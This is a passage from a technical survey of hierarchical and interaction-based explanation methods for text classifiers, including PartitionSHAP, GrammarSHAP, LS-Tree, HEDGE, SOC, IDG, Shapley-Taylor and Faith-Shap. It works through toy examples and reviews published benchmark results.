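| 32 | 684 | 4.3 billion |
| 256 | 43,692 | about $10^{77}$ |

This matters for text because the parse tree of an English sentence is often close to a chain. In "I think that she said that he knew", each clause contains the next, so a tree that follows the grammar is far from balanced.

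Even with a balanced tree, a 325-word review would need about 70,000 queries, assuming one token per word. The code's default limit is 500, enough to complete a balanced tree of about 27 tokens. When the queries run out, the method divides each unfinished block's score equally among its tokens. If it stopped after four queries in the example above, "not" and "really" would each score −0.75, although "really" has no effect. The scores would still add up to −1, so checking the total wouldn't reveal the problem.

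The SHAP tutorial page *Partition explainer* acknowledges that the method often leaves scores on blocks it has not finished splitting, and argues that this suits text, where a score for a continuous passage makes sense. That is reasonable if the explanation shows one score for the passage, but showing a separate number for each word is misleading because the numbers may only reflect the passage's average.

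The rule for choosing the next block can also miss important words. Suppose a phrase contains "brilliant", which adds 3, and "dreadful", which subtracts 3. The phrase has no overall effect, so PartitionSHAP leaves it until last and may give both words a score of zero.

The code also has a faster option that considers only one context for each block, with the rest of the text either always masked or always visible. This takes about two queries per token. It assigns the joint effect of each pair of blocks to the larger block that contains them. With the rest of the text masked, the toy text gets 2 for "good", 0 for the other words and −3 for the text as a whole. The 2 and the −3 are the text's two nonzero interaction terms. But when the code converts these scores to word scores, it divides the −3 equally among all three words and returns −1, −1 and 1, the same as the Myerson values.

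### GrammarSHAP

The groups in a PartitionSHAP tree need not be grammatical phrases. *GrammarSHAP* (Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues, 2022) gets its groups from a constituency parser, a program that divides a sentence into grammatical units. In "the plot was really intense", for example, "the plot" is one unit and "was really intense" is another, which contains the smaller unit "really intense".

GrammarSHAP starts with single words and moves up the parse until each sentence is one group. At each level, it runs KernelSHAP with the groups as players, so it always masks or restores a complete group. This produces explanations at different levels of detail. The parser handles only whole words, so the method also has to match its groups to the word pieces that models such as BERT use.

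Because each level is a separate game, the scores at one level need not add up to those at the next. In "far from perfect", each word scores −1 at the word level. If the next level groups "far from", that phrase scores −1.5, and "perfect" also changes from −1 to −1.5, although it is still a single word. A reader comparing levels could mistake this change for new information about "perfect". The Owen value avoids this problem by using one set of scores that adds up at every level.

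KernelSHAP usually replaces missing words with words from a background data set. Mosca and colleagues found that this was slow and highlighted only groups with the same sentiment as the whole text. They also found that it gave high scores to the separator token, which changed the length of the text when it appeared as a replacement. They used mask tokens instead and report that the explainer became 60 times faster.

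They compared three methods on 20 texts, half from IMDB and half from SST-2, a collection of shorter film reviews. The model was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and they ran it on a laptop. "Additive KernelSHAP" is their name for scoring single words and adding up the scores within each phrase.

| Method | How it scores a phrase | Average time per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| PartitionSHAP | recursion down a binary tree | 2 seconds |
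| GrammarSHAP | KernelSHAP with the phrase as a player | 183 seconds |
| Additive KernelSHAP | sum of word scores | 3,554 seconds |

The difference between 183 and 3,554 seconds is probably due more to mask tokens than to grammar, because additive KernelSHAP used the library's standard settings. The paper doesn't report how many queries each method made, so the times are weak evidence of which method uses its queries best.

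Mosca and colleagues compared the quality of the explanations only through examples. They found that PartitionSHAP's groups were too coarse and that additive KernelSHAP missed passages whose sentiment differed from the overall verdict, while GrammarSHAP identified both positive and negative passages. But the methods also differed in how they replaced missing words, so these examples can't show that the grammatical groups were responsible for the differences. The researchers acknowledge the need for quantitative tests and call them their first priority for future work.

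Each branching point in PartitionSHAP's binary tree joins two blocks, and a block can contain any number of tokens. Their criticism that the tree considers only pairs of tokens at each level is therefore also too strong.

### LS-Tree

Chen and Jordan (2019), in *LS-Tree*, also use a constituency parser, but for a different purpose. Jianbo Chen and Michael Jordan had worked together on L-Shapley and C-Shapley the year before. Their new method queries the model once for each unit in the parse, with everything outside the unit masked, and then finds the word scores $\psi_i$ that best predict the results:

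$$\min_{\psi}\sum_{S\in\text{parse}}\Bigl(v(S)-\sum_{i\in S}\psi_i\Bigr)^2.$$

Here $v(S)$ is the log probability of the chosen class minus the log probability of that class for a fully masked text. A parse of $d$ words contains at most $2d-1$ different units, so LS-Tree needs at most about half as many queries as the regression version of C-Shapley used in its tests. Both methods query only unbroken runs of words, but LS-Tree takes its runs from the parse and weights them equally.

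For "not really good", a parser would normally group "really good" first and then add "not". There are five units to query:

| Unit | Model's value | Sum of fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0 | −1.125 |
| "really" | 0 | −0.375 |
| "good" | 2 | 1.625 |
| "really good" | 2 | 1.25 |
| "not really good" | −1 | 0.125 |

The fit spreads the unexpected value of the full text over all three words, so "really" gets a negative score even though the model ignores it. The scores add up to 0.125 instead of −1. LS-Tree therefore satisfies neither the null-player property nor efficiency. It still gives each word only one score, and the information about phrases comes from a further step.

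### The link to the Banzhaf value

Chen and Jordan justify their fit by connecting it to the Banzhaf value, an alternative to the Shapley value that John Banzhaf proposed in the 1960s for measuring power in voting. The Banzhaf value is a word's average marginal contribution with equal weight for every coalition:

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^{d-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

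The Shapley value instead gives equal weight to every coalition size. In "far from perfect", each word completes the expression in one of four coalitions, so its Banzhaf value is $w/4$. If we merge "far" and "from" into one player, that player completes the expression in one of two coalitions and scores $w/2$, the sum of the two words' separate scores. Chen and Jordan call this property 2-efficiency and describe it as immunity to artificially merging two features.

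This removes the difference between $2w/3$ and $w/2$ for two-word phrases, but the scores no longer add up to the model's output, since the three words' scores total only $3w/4$. Merging all three words into one player gives that player the full $w$, so the score of a longer phrase can still differ from the sum of its words' scores. The score of "perfect" also doubles when the other two words merge.

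The link between LS-Tree and the Banzhaf value is weaker than Chen and Jordan suggest. They rely on a result by Peter Hammer and Ron Holzman that Banzhaf values are the coefficients of the best linear approximation to a game. That result requires a constant term, and the formula in the 2019 preprint has none. If two words add 1 only when both are present, each has a Banzhaf value of 1/2, but fitting this formula to all the coalitions gives each word 1/3. Even with a constant, a parse contains only a few of the coalitions, so the fit may not keep the Banzhaf value's properties.

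### Reading interactions from the parse

If a model only adds up word effects, the fitted scores match every unit exactly. Chen and Jordan therefore define an interaction as a departure from additivity and measure how much each unit changes the fit. The idea comes from Cook's distance, a standard measure of how strongly one data point influences a regression.

To score a unit, the method first removes all the larger units that contain it, since they include the same words and would hide its influence. It then fits the word scores with and without the unit. The absolute interaction score is the distance between the two sets of word scores, and the signed version is the total change in them.

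In the toy text, fitting the scores without the full text gives 0, 0 and 2. Adding the full text changes them to −1.125, −0.375 and 1.625, a total change of −1.875. Adding "really good" does not change the scores. LS-Tree therefore locates the interaction where "not" joins "really good", although its score is −1.875 instead of the true joint effect of −3. In the additive model with the same Shapley values, every such interaction score would be zero, so LS-Tree distinguishes the two models.

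The score can't identify exactly which words interact. It shows that "not" interacts with something in "really good", but an interaction with "really" could produce a similar score to one with "good". If a unit has three or more parts, the score doesn't show which of them act together.

Chen and Jordan applied the method to a linear model, a CNN, an LSTM and BERT on three collections of reviews. In "Funny but perilously slight", BERT's strongest interaction was between "funny" and "but perilously slight". They also examined the word "while" in three reviews. In the one where it marked a contrast, its interaction with its neighbours was 2.2 times BERT's average score, compared with less than 0.1 times in the two where it referred to time.

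These results fit what the grammar would lead one to expect, but they come from only three reviews. The method also gave high scores to single words like "not". Chen and Jordan suggest that such words may occur more often in negative reviews, which would lead a model to treat them as negative in any context. They didn't compare LS-Tree with other explanation methods or check its interaction scores against exact values.

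### Dependence on the tree

Fixing the groups in advance makes the scores depend on how the analyst divides the text. Many readers would treat "far from" as a unit, because it means roughly "not". A parser would normally group "from perfect" and add "far" afterwards. The Owen values for the same model are then quite different:

| Grouping | "far" | "from" | "perfect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No groups | −1 | −1 | −1 |
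| "far from" + "perfect" | −0.75 | −0.75 | −1.5 |
| "far" + "from perfect" | −1.5 | −0.75 | −0.75 |

The most important word is "perfect" with one grouping and "far" with the other. All three rows add up to −3, and the model gives no reason to prefer any of them. For exact Owen values, the choice of grouping matters only when three or more words act together, but LS-Tree and PartitionSHAP with limited queries can depend on the tree even without such interactions.

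A parser can also make mistakes, especially in reviews with missing punctuation or unusual spelling. Even a correct parse describes the sentence, not how a model processes it. Parsers also work on one sentence at a time. For longer texts, Chen and Jordan parse each sentence separately and join the parses at the top, but they don't consider interactions between sentences.

SHAP's default tree for text is built to "align with sentence structure", according to a code comment quoted in *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记*, a Chinese-language blog post. Analysts can supply their own tree instead, and SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* introduces a newer tool, CoalitionExplainer, that gives them more control over the groups.

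The best evidence that the tree matters comes from images. Rashid and colleagues compared PartitionSHAP's usual rectangular blocks with blocks that follow colours and outlines. In most of their tests, the colour-based blocks matched the objects in the images better for the same number of queries. Twenty people also ranked explanations from four methods, and they put the colour-based blocks first in 51% of cases and the rectangular blocks first in 6%.

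One of these experiments used an artificial linear model, for which the exact scores are the same with any tree. The colour-based blocks still did better, so their advantage there must come from the limited number of queries. Dividing an unfinished block's score equally causes little error if everything in the block has a similar effect. That may not be true of grammatical phrases, since a phrase like "superb acting but no plot" combines opposite effects.

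None of these papers compares different trees on the same texts to measure which gives better explanations. An analyst can still compute the scores with two plausible trees and check whether the important phrases stay the same. If they change, the explanation depends partly on the chosen tree, and the analyst can find out which words the model combines only by querying it further.

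## Can the grouping be found from the model itself?

A parser groups words by grammar, even where the model combines them differently. An analyst can instead measure which parts of a text interact in the model and group them accordingly. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) introduced one such method, HEDGE (Hierarchical Explanation via Divisive Generation). HEDGE starts with the whole text and repeatedly splits it where the two sides interact least, until only single words are left. The paper's first author, Hanjie Chen, is a different person from Jianbo Chen, who developed L-Shapley and C-Shapley.

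### HEDGE

At each step, HEDGE considers every place where it could cut one of the current pieces in two. Suppose a cut would divide a piece into $a$ and $b$. Let $\mathcal{N}_m$ be the set containing $a$, $b$ and their $m$ neighbouring pieces, and let $M$ be the number of pieces in this set. The interaction across the cut is

$$\varphi(a,b)=\sum_{S\subseteq \mathcal{N}_m\setminus\{a,b\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-2)!}{(M-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{a,b\})-v(S\cup\{a\})-v(S\cup\{b\})+v(S)\bigr].$$

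$v$ is the model's probability for the class it predicts from the full text, with padding in place of missing words. The bracket is the amount $a$ and $b$ add together minus the amounts they add separately, when the pieces in $S$ are visible. The fractions are the Shapley weights for a game in which $a$ and $b$ count as one player, so they sum to 1.

The restriction to neighbours is the same idea as in L-Shapley, which Chen, Zheng and Ji cite. They set $m = 2$. A candidate cut takes 16 queries if that means one neighbour on each side, or 64 if it means two.

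HEDGE's neighbours are pieces of text rather than single words. A neighbourhood covers much of the text after the first few cuts, when the pieces are still long, and only a few words towards the end. HEDGE can therefore detect some long-range interactions that L-Shapley of order 1 would miss, but only while the words involved are still inside large pieces.

Once HEDGE has made a cut, it scores the two new pieces. The score $\psi$ of a piece $a$ is the classification margin, which is the probability of the predicted class $\hat y$ minus the highest probability of any other class:

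$$\psi(a)=f_{\hat y}(a)-\max_{y\neq\hat y} f_y(a).$$

Each probability comes from running the model on that piece alone. The margin is not a Shapley value, and the scores of two pieces need not add up to the score of the larger piece they came from.

In "not really good", the toy model predicts a negative verdict with a probability of 73%. HEDGE can cut after "not" or after "really", and the interaction is 0.61 in both cases, because either cut separates "not" from "good". If it cuts after "not", the scores are:

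| Piece | Probability of a negative verdict | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| "not really good" | 73% | 0.46 |
| "not" | 50% | 0 |
| "really good" | 12% | −0.76 |
| "really" | 50% | 0 |
| "good" | 12% | −0.76 |

The table shows the reversal that was not visible in the Shapley values. "Really good" counts strongly against a negative verdict, but with "not" added, the phrase counts for one. The additive model with the same Shapley values would give "not" a margin of 0.64 and "good" −0.24, so HEDGE distinguishes the two models.

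The rule for choosing a cut is flawed as printed because it takes the lowest value of $\varphi$, not the value closest to zero. It therefore treats a strong negative interaction as weaker than none. Suppose a model starts at a 50% probability of a positive verdict on "not good but fun". "Good" adds 10 points, "fun" adds 30, and the interaction between "not" and "good" subtracts 20, for a total of 70%. The interaction is −0.2 across the cut after "not" and zero across the other two, so HEDGE would first separate the only two words that interact. Using the absolute value would prevent this, and the published code may do so.

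Chen, Zheng and Ji describe the method's complexity as proportional to the length of the text, but this covers only the scoring of pieces. A 20-word sentence has 39 pieces to score, and finding the cuts takes up to 190 evaluations of $\varphi$. At 16 queries per evaluation, that is about 3,000 queries if the method doesn't reuse earlier results.

### HEDGE in masking tests

Chen, Zheng and Ji tested HEDGE on an LSTM, a CNN and BERT, using the film reviews in SST-2 and a random sample of 2,000 from IMDB. BERT was the most accurate model, with 92.4% on SST-2 and 93.0% on IMDB. They deleted the top-scored 20% of words from each text and measured the average fall in the probability of the predicted class:

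| Method | SST-2, LSTM | SST-2, CNN | SST-2, BERT | IMDB, LSTM | IMDB, CNN | IMDB, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.458 | 0.494 | 0.479 | 0.783 | 0.719 | 0.411 |
| SampleShapley | 0.450 | 0.487 | 0.462 | 0.757 | 0.707 | 0.355 |
| LIME | 0.444 | 0.473 | 0.134 | 0.764 | 0.691 | 0.060 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.441 | 0.434 | 0.464 | 0.630 | 0.598 | 0.335 |
| L-Shapley | 0.431 | 0.425 | 0.435 | 0.637 | 0.623 | 0.347 |
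| C-Shapley | 0.423 | 0.415 | 0.410 | 0.629 | 0.613 | 0.331 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.360 | 0.387 | 0.411 | 0.542 | 0.464 | 0.223 |

L-Shapley beat C-Shapley in every column, whereas C-Shapley had led by a wide margin on Yahoo in the 2018 tests. Both scored close to leave-one-out, which needs only about one query per word. The paper doesn't report the neighbourhood size or number of queries for either method, so a larger neighbourhood might have done better.

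HEDGE came first throughout, but this result doesn't depend on its tree. To compare it with methods that score words, Chen, Zheng and Ji used only the single words at the bottom of the hierarchy. Each word's score is the model's margin on that word alone, so it doesn't depend on how the text was split. The table therefore shows that running the model on one word at a time can rank words well. SampleShapley came close with 100 samples, but they say it took 200 times as much computation as HEDGE. That ratio seems to leave out HEDGE's search for where to split the text.

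A second test did use the phrases. Chen, Zheng and Ji took the highest-scoring piece of each text, scattered its words to random positions, and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell, averaged over 100 shuffles. The average fall was 0.020 on SST-2 and 0.050 on IMDB for the LSTM, and 0.124 and 0.103 for BERT. When an older hierarchical method, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), chose the pieces for the LSTM, the falls were 0.015 and 0.038. But scattering almost any phrase damages a text, and the test did not include randomly chosen phrases for comparison.

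On one positive review, HEDGE's first splits of the text for BERT isolated the phrase "not a bad", and BERT classified the review correctly. The LSTM's hierarchy showed no such combination, and "bad" pushed the LSTM's prediction toward negative.

HEDGE could also work from the bottom up, by merging the pieces that interact most strongly. Chen, Zheng and Ji found that this worked less well. In their example, "a waste of good performance", "waste" and "good" came together only in the last merge. They attribute the weaker results to larger errors at the bottom, where there are many pieces and the method considers only a few neighbours. An early mistake then affects every later merge.

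### Scoring a phrase independently of its context

*Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) argues that a useful hierarchy needs phrase scores that don't depend on the surrounding words. Otherwise, the separate scores of two phrases already include part of the effect of combining them, and comparing the combined phrase's score with their sum can't isolate that effect.

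Contextual decomposition, which W. James Murdoch and colleagues published in 2018, was an attempt to find what a phrase contributes by itself. It opens up the network instead of masking words. At every layer, it splits the numbers that the network computes into a part $\beta$ that comes from the phrase alone and a part $\gamma$ that involves other words. Linear layers are easy to split. The difficulty comes with activation functions, the nonlinear steps between them. Leaving out the network's constant terms, contextual decomposition passes the phrase's part through an activation $\sigma$ as

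$$\beta'=\tfrac12\bigl[\sigma(\beta+\gamma)-\sigma(\gamma)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[\sigma(\beta)-\sigma(0)\bigr].$$

This is the Shapley formula for a game with two players, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, so the result depends on the context. Suppose $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero and $\beta$ is 2. If the other words contribute $\gamma = 1$, the result for the phrase is 2. If they contribute −3, it is 1. ACD, a later version by Chandan Singh and colleagues that builds a hierarchy by merging phrases, uses $\sigma(\beta)$ instead. But it divides each layer's constant term in proportion to the sizes of the two parts, so the other words still affect the score.

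Jin and colleagues instead average over many contexts. For a phrase $p$, they keep the phrase, replace the $N$ words around it with words drawn from a language model, and measure how much the output changes when padding replaces the phrase:

$$\phi(p)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{contexts}}\bigl[s(\text{context with }p)-s(\text{context without }p)\bigr],$$

where $s$ is the model's output before conversion to a probability. They call this method sampling and occlusion (SOC). A related method, SCD, applies the same averaging inside contextual decomposition, at every activation. In their tests, they replaced 10 words around each phrase and drew 20 samples, so SOC needed 40 queries per phrase as well as the language model's own computation.

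In the toy text, suppose one in ten sampled contexts for "good" contains "not". "Good" adds 2 in nine contexts and −1 in the tenth, so its score is 1.7. This score describes what "good" usually does in this model rather than what it does in "not really good". Jin and colleagues accept this and say their approach is similar to explaining a model's general behaviour. The reader can see the negation only when a positive score for "good" appears below a negative score for the whole phrase.

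SOC keeps the distant words and replaces the nearby ones, which is almost the opposite of L-Shapley, which uses the actual nearby words and masks the distant ones. In a long review, the distant words can therefore still influence SOC's score. If they already make the model's prediction nearly certain, removing the phrase may barely change it. Jin and colleagues suggest that Shapley values could replace simple masking in such cases.

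They tested the word scores against the weights of a simple linear model that ignores word order. For phrases they used SST-2, in which people had rated the sentiment of every phrase in the parse trees. The numbers below are correlations for SST-2:

| Method | BERT, words | BERT, phrases | LSTM, words | LSTM, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| SCD | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
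| GradSHAP | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Running the model on the phrase alone | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Masking the phrase in its text | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| ACD | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

SOC did much better than contextual decomposition on BERT. Its lead over GradSHAP, a gradient-based method with additive scores, was smaller: for phrases, SOC scored 0.66 and GradSHAP 0.60. On the LSTM, running the model on the phrase alone did about as well as SOC.

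Running BERT on a single word did poorly here, with a correlation of 0.20, yet HEDGE scores words in much the same way and did best in its masking tests. This may be partly because Jin and colleagues made BERT ignore the other words instead of replacing them with padding. The tests also measure different things. The linear model gives each word one weight for all texts, so the word test favours scores that don't depend on context. The phrase test favours scores that agree with human readers, and these can be less faithful to the model if it processes a phrase differently than readers do.

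Jin and colleagues also varied the number of replaced words. The correlations rose at first and then levelled off, which they take as evidence that words rarely interact with distant ones. The result gives some support to L-Shapley's assumption, but only for short film reviews.

SOC and SCD score phrases but don't determine which phrases to score. On SST-2, the phrases came from the parse trees supplied with the data. For a task of identifying relations between people and organisations, Jin and colleagues combined SOC and SCD scores with ACD's merging procedure. The combined method identified "a sister" followed by a person's name as the LSTM's evidence that two people were siblings.

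### Joining words that are not adjacent

Both HEDGE and the parse trees allow only unbroken stretches of text as groups. In "not really good", neither could group "not" and "good" without "really". Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection*, call this restriction the connecting rule and drop it. They argue that it doesn't suit transformers, which can combine words at any distance. It also works poorly for tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the important words are often in different sentences.

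Their method starts from single words and merges the two groups that interact most strongly, wherever they are in the text. It can use any existing scoring method. The interaction between groups $g_i$ and $g_j$ is the amount by which each group's score changes when the other is removed:

$$\varphi_{ij}=\bigl|A(g_i)-A_{-g_j}(g_i)\bigr|+\bigl|A(g_j)-A_{-g_i}(g_j)\bigr|.$$

$A$ is the chosen scoring method, and the subscript marks the removed group. With leave-one-out as $A$, "not" scores −3 when "good" is present and 0 when it isn't. "Good" scores −1 with "not" and 2 without it. Each score changes by 3, so $\varphi$ is 6 for this pair. "Really" doesn't interact with either word, so the method merges "not" and "good" first, which is the right grouping for this model.

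For leave-one-out, the two differences are always equal, so $\varphi$ is twice the size of the pair's interaction with all other words visible. Measuring the interaction only in that context can hide redundancy. If three words repeat the same clue and any one of them is enough, removing one or two changes nothing, so every pair among them has an interaction of zero and the method has no basis for grouping them.

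For a 20-word text, the leave-one-out version computes 361 interaction scores, which takes about 380 queries if it reuses earlier results. The version based on LIME drew 2,000 masked texts per example. Ju and colleagues limited it to ten layers of merging to save computation.

They tested both versions on BERT, using SST-2 and MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which the model decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They removed the top-scored 10% or 20% of words, either by deleting them or by padding. For hierarchical methods, they removed whole groups in order of score and skipped any group that exceeded the limit. The hierarchy therefore did affect the results in this test. The average falls in the predicted class's probability were:

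| Method | Average fall, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ju and colleagues' method, with LIME | 68.5 |
| Ju and colleagues' method, with leave-one-out | 63.6 |
| LIME | 62.5 |
| HEDGE | 54.7 |
| L-Shapley | 53.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 52.5 |
| ACD | 47.9 |

LIME's strong result conflicts with the HEDGE experiments. For BERT on SST-2 with 20% of words deleted, Chen, Zheng and Ji report a fall of 13 points for LIME and 48 for HEDGE, while Ju and colleagues report 56 for LIME and 44 for HEDGE. The two BERT models were about equally accurate, so the settings for LIME may explain much of the gap. Rankings from a single paper can therefore depend heavily on how its authors ran the competing methods.

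To test the connecting rule, Ju and colleagues compared their leave-one-out version, which could merge non-adjacent groups, with one that merged only adjacent groups and one that merged groups at random. The leave-one-out version did best on both data sets, followed by the adjacent-only version. Random merging helped slightly on SST-2 and hardly at all on MNLI. This is good evidence that requiring adjacency excludes useful groups, although they acknowledge that masking tests tend to favour methods based on removing words.

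Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PE*, try to build such hierarchies faster. They train two projections of the model's internal word representations, one to reflect the class labels and one to reflect grammar. They combine distances in the projected spaces with a score for each word's contribution, and merge words in order of the result. They report that the method is six times as fast as Ju and colleagues' LIME version and causes larger falls in masking tests. They present the contribution score as an estimate of the Shapley value, but its formula gives a leave-one-out score. The method uses a dependency parse to train the grammar projection, so the groups don't come from the model alone.

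### Integrated Directional Gradients

The Shapley properties specify how to divide a total among single players. Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese (2021), in *Integrated Directional Gradients*, instead list properties that the scores of groups should have. Four come from game theory:

- no group has a negative score;
- the empty group scores zero;
- a group scores at least as much as any part of it;
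- two separate groups score at least as much together as the sum of their individual scores.

Four more conditions are adapted from earlier work on gradients. An input that affects the output must raise the score of its groups above zero, and an input that never affects the output must add nothing to the score. Inputs with the same effect and the same place in the structure must count equally, and two networks that compute the same function must receive the same scores.

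Their method, IDG, uses gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as the input numbers change. It moves in a straight line from a neutral input $b$, with all word representations set to zero, to the actual text $x$. For each group $S$, it averages the gradient in the direction of that group:

$$\text{IDG}(S)=\int_0^1 \nabla f\bigl(b+\alpha(x-b)\bigr)\cdot \hat z_S\;d\alpha.$$

Here $\hat z_S$ is a direction of length 1 that changes only the inputs in $S$. A group's dividend is the size of this average divided by the sum of these sizes over all groups. A group's score is its own dividend plus those of all the smaller groups inside it, so the whole text scores 1. Like LS-Tree, IDG takes its groups from a parse tree rather than discovering them from the model. But it doesn't need separate queries for each group, because it uses the same gradients for all of them.

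IDG's dividends don't isolate joint effects, unlike the Harsanyi dividends whose name they share. A group's average gradient is the sum of its members' integrated gradients, a standard score for single inputs, divided by the length of the group's combined change. If two inputs both go from 0 to 1, each has an integrated gradient of 1 in the additive model $x_1 + x_2$ and also in $2x_1x_2$, where neither input has any effect alone. IDG therefore gives both models identical scores, with the pair's dividend making up 41% of the total.

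The method also appears to break one of its own axioms. If the model is $x_1$, the second input has no effect and should add nothing to any group, but IDG gives the first input a score of 0.59 and the pair a score of 1. Sikdar and colleagues' proof that all eight axioms hold does not account for the change in the length of the direction when an input joins a group, or for the extra dividend that the larger group receives.

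Sikdar and colleagues present examples and a comparison of properties, but they omit masking tests because models may behave unpredictably on masked text. They also claim that IDG has the advantage of evaluating the model only on realistic inputs. But IDG evaluates the model at points between the neutral input and the text. These points are mixtures that don't correspond to real words, so the model may behave unpredictably on them too.

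In his University of Barcelona master's thesis, *Explaining Word Interactions Using Integrated Directional Gradients*, Ballestero Ribó (2025) ran the missing tests. He trained BERT to detect hate speech in social media posts, with 90.3% accuracy, and compared IDG with integrated gradients and SHAP. He computed the SHAP scores with PartitionSHAP, so strictly speaking they are nested Owen values.

For single words, IDG agreed best with the words that human annotators had marked as hateful, scoring 0.81 out of 1, compared with 0.77 for SHAP and 0.75 for integrated gradients. But it did worst in both tests of faithfulness. Masking its top-scored words lowered the model's confidence by 0.08 on average over all score thresholds, compared with 0.13 for SHAP. The other test keeps only the top-scored words and gives a higher score when the model stays confident. IDG scored 0.68 on it and SHAP 0.73.

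For phrases, IDG's results rose to 0.13 and 0.72, about the same as SHAP's for words. Ballestero Ribó concludes that scores for phrases can capture more of the model's behaviour. But he didn't test SHAP's phrase scores, and the tests become easier as the units grow. At the top of the tree, the whole post is one unit, so masking it removes all the evidence and keeping it preserves everything, whichever method scored it. He gives the upper levels less weight to offset this, but that doesn't make results for phrases comparable with those for words.

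### Can people use a hierarchy?

A hierarchy contains more information than a list of word scores, but it takes more work to read. A 325-word review has 325 word scores but 649 pieces in a HEDGE hierarchy. Ju and colleagues can't draw their groups as an ordinary tree over the text, because the words in a group may be far apart. They show only the newly merged group at each level, so the reader has to keep track of the other groups.

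A hierarchy is also harder to check. Anyone can verify one of HEDGE's scores by running the model on that piece of text. To verify a cut, they would have to compute the interaction at every other place HEDGE could have cut, and the diagram doesn't show those values.

Chen, Zheng and Ji tested explanations on nine people recruited online. The participants saw 100 IMDB reviews with the top-scored words or phrases from each method and guessed what the LSTM had predicted. The shares of correct guesses were:

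| Method | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| HEDGE | 89% |
| LIME | 85% |
| Leave-one-out | 82% |
| SampleShapley | 78% |
| L-Shapley | 75% |
| C-Shapley | 73% |
| ACD | 68% |
| KernelSHAP | 56% |

A difference of four points on 100 reviews could easily be chance, so the study doesn't establish that HEDGE is better than LIME. Participants also saw only the top feature, not the hierarchy, and it was limited to five words because longer features were hard for people to use. HEDGE chooses as its top feature the text that the model classifies most confidently by itself, which should make the model's prediction easy to guess even if the rest of the hierarchy is wrong.

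The participants in Jin and colleagues' study did see hierarchies, and ranked them by how much each made them trust the model. For BERT on SST-2, they ranked SOC significantly above ACD and GradSHAP. For the LSTM that identified relations, they preferred SCD to contextual decomposition. Because every explanation was a tree, the study didn't test whether people prefer trees to lists. Trust is also a doubtful measure of quality, since a convincing explanation can make people trust a model that is wrong.

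Ju and colleagues ran no user study because they thought a reliable one would have to be very large. They published all their explanations online instead. Neither Sikdar and colleagues nor Ballestero Ribó ran one. A direct test would show some people the tree and others the word scores for the same predictions, then ask both groups what the model would do if someone deleted "not". The tree ought to help most with questions like this, because the answer depends on how the words combine.

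Such a test would be most useful for transformers. When Chen, Zheng and Ji repeated their guessing task with HEDGE's explanations of other models, people guessed correctly 84% of the time for the CNN but only 75% for BERT. They suggest that more accurate models may be harder to interpret. BERT may instead have relied on combinations that don't fit into five words.

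## Can the interactions themselves be scored?

A hierarchy shows how a phrase's score changes as words join it, but the reader has to work out the joint effect from the differences between levels. A more direct response to the objection about context is to keep single words as players and also score the joint effects of sets of words. HEDGE computes such scores but uses them only to decide where to split the text, while the methods below present them as the explanation.

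### Three ways to score a pair

The oldest of these scores, the Shapley interaction index, dates from the 1990s. For two words $i$ and $j$ in a text of $d$ words, it is

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the joint effect of the two words when the words in $S$ are visible, as in HEDGE's formula. In "not really good", the joint effect of "not" and "good" is −3 whether or not "really" is visible, so the pair scores −3. The other two pairs score 0.

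For single words, the index is the ordinary Shapley value, which already includes half of the pair's −3 in the score of each of its two words. Adding the pair's −3 to the word scores of −1.5, 0 and 0.5 gives −4, but the model returns −1. The index therefore doesn't satisfy efficiency when words and pairs are scored together.

Two later indices restore efficiency. Both require the analyst to choose a maximum order, which is the size of the largest set that gets a score. Mukund Sundararajan, Kedar Dhamdhere and Ashish Agarwal introduced the Shapley-Taylor index in 2020. It gives every set below the maximum order exactly its own interaction term $m(T)$, and shares the terms of larger sets equally among the sets of the maximum order. At order 2, the scores are

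$$I_i=m(\{i\}),\qquad I_{ij}=\sum_{T\supseteq\{i,j\}}\frac{m(T)}{\binom{|T|}{2}}.$$

For the toy text, this gives 2 for "good", 0 each for "not" and "really", and −3 for the pair "not" and "good". We can predict the model's output for any coalition by adding the scores of the words and pairs in it. "Good" alone gives 2, "not" and "good" give 2 − 3 = −1, and the sums for the other coalitions also match the model's outputs. No list of three word scores can match them all. The additive model with the same Shapley values would have a pair score of 0, so the pair score distinguishes the two models.

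Faith-Shap, which Che-Ping Tsai, Chih-Kuan Yeh and Pradeep Ravikumar published in 2023, instead chooses the scores that best predict the model's output while matching it exactly on the empty and full texts. It uses KernelSHAP's regression with the same weights, but adds a coefficient for each pair, or for each larger set up to the maximum order. On the toy text, the fit is perfect and the scores are the same as Shapley-Taylor's.

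The two indices differ when more words act together than the maximum order allows. At order 2, there is no place for the −3 that the three words of "far from perfect" produce only together, so each index has to put it somewhere:

| Index | Each word | Each pair | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | −1 | −1.5 | −7.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.5 | −1.5 | −3 |

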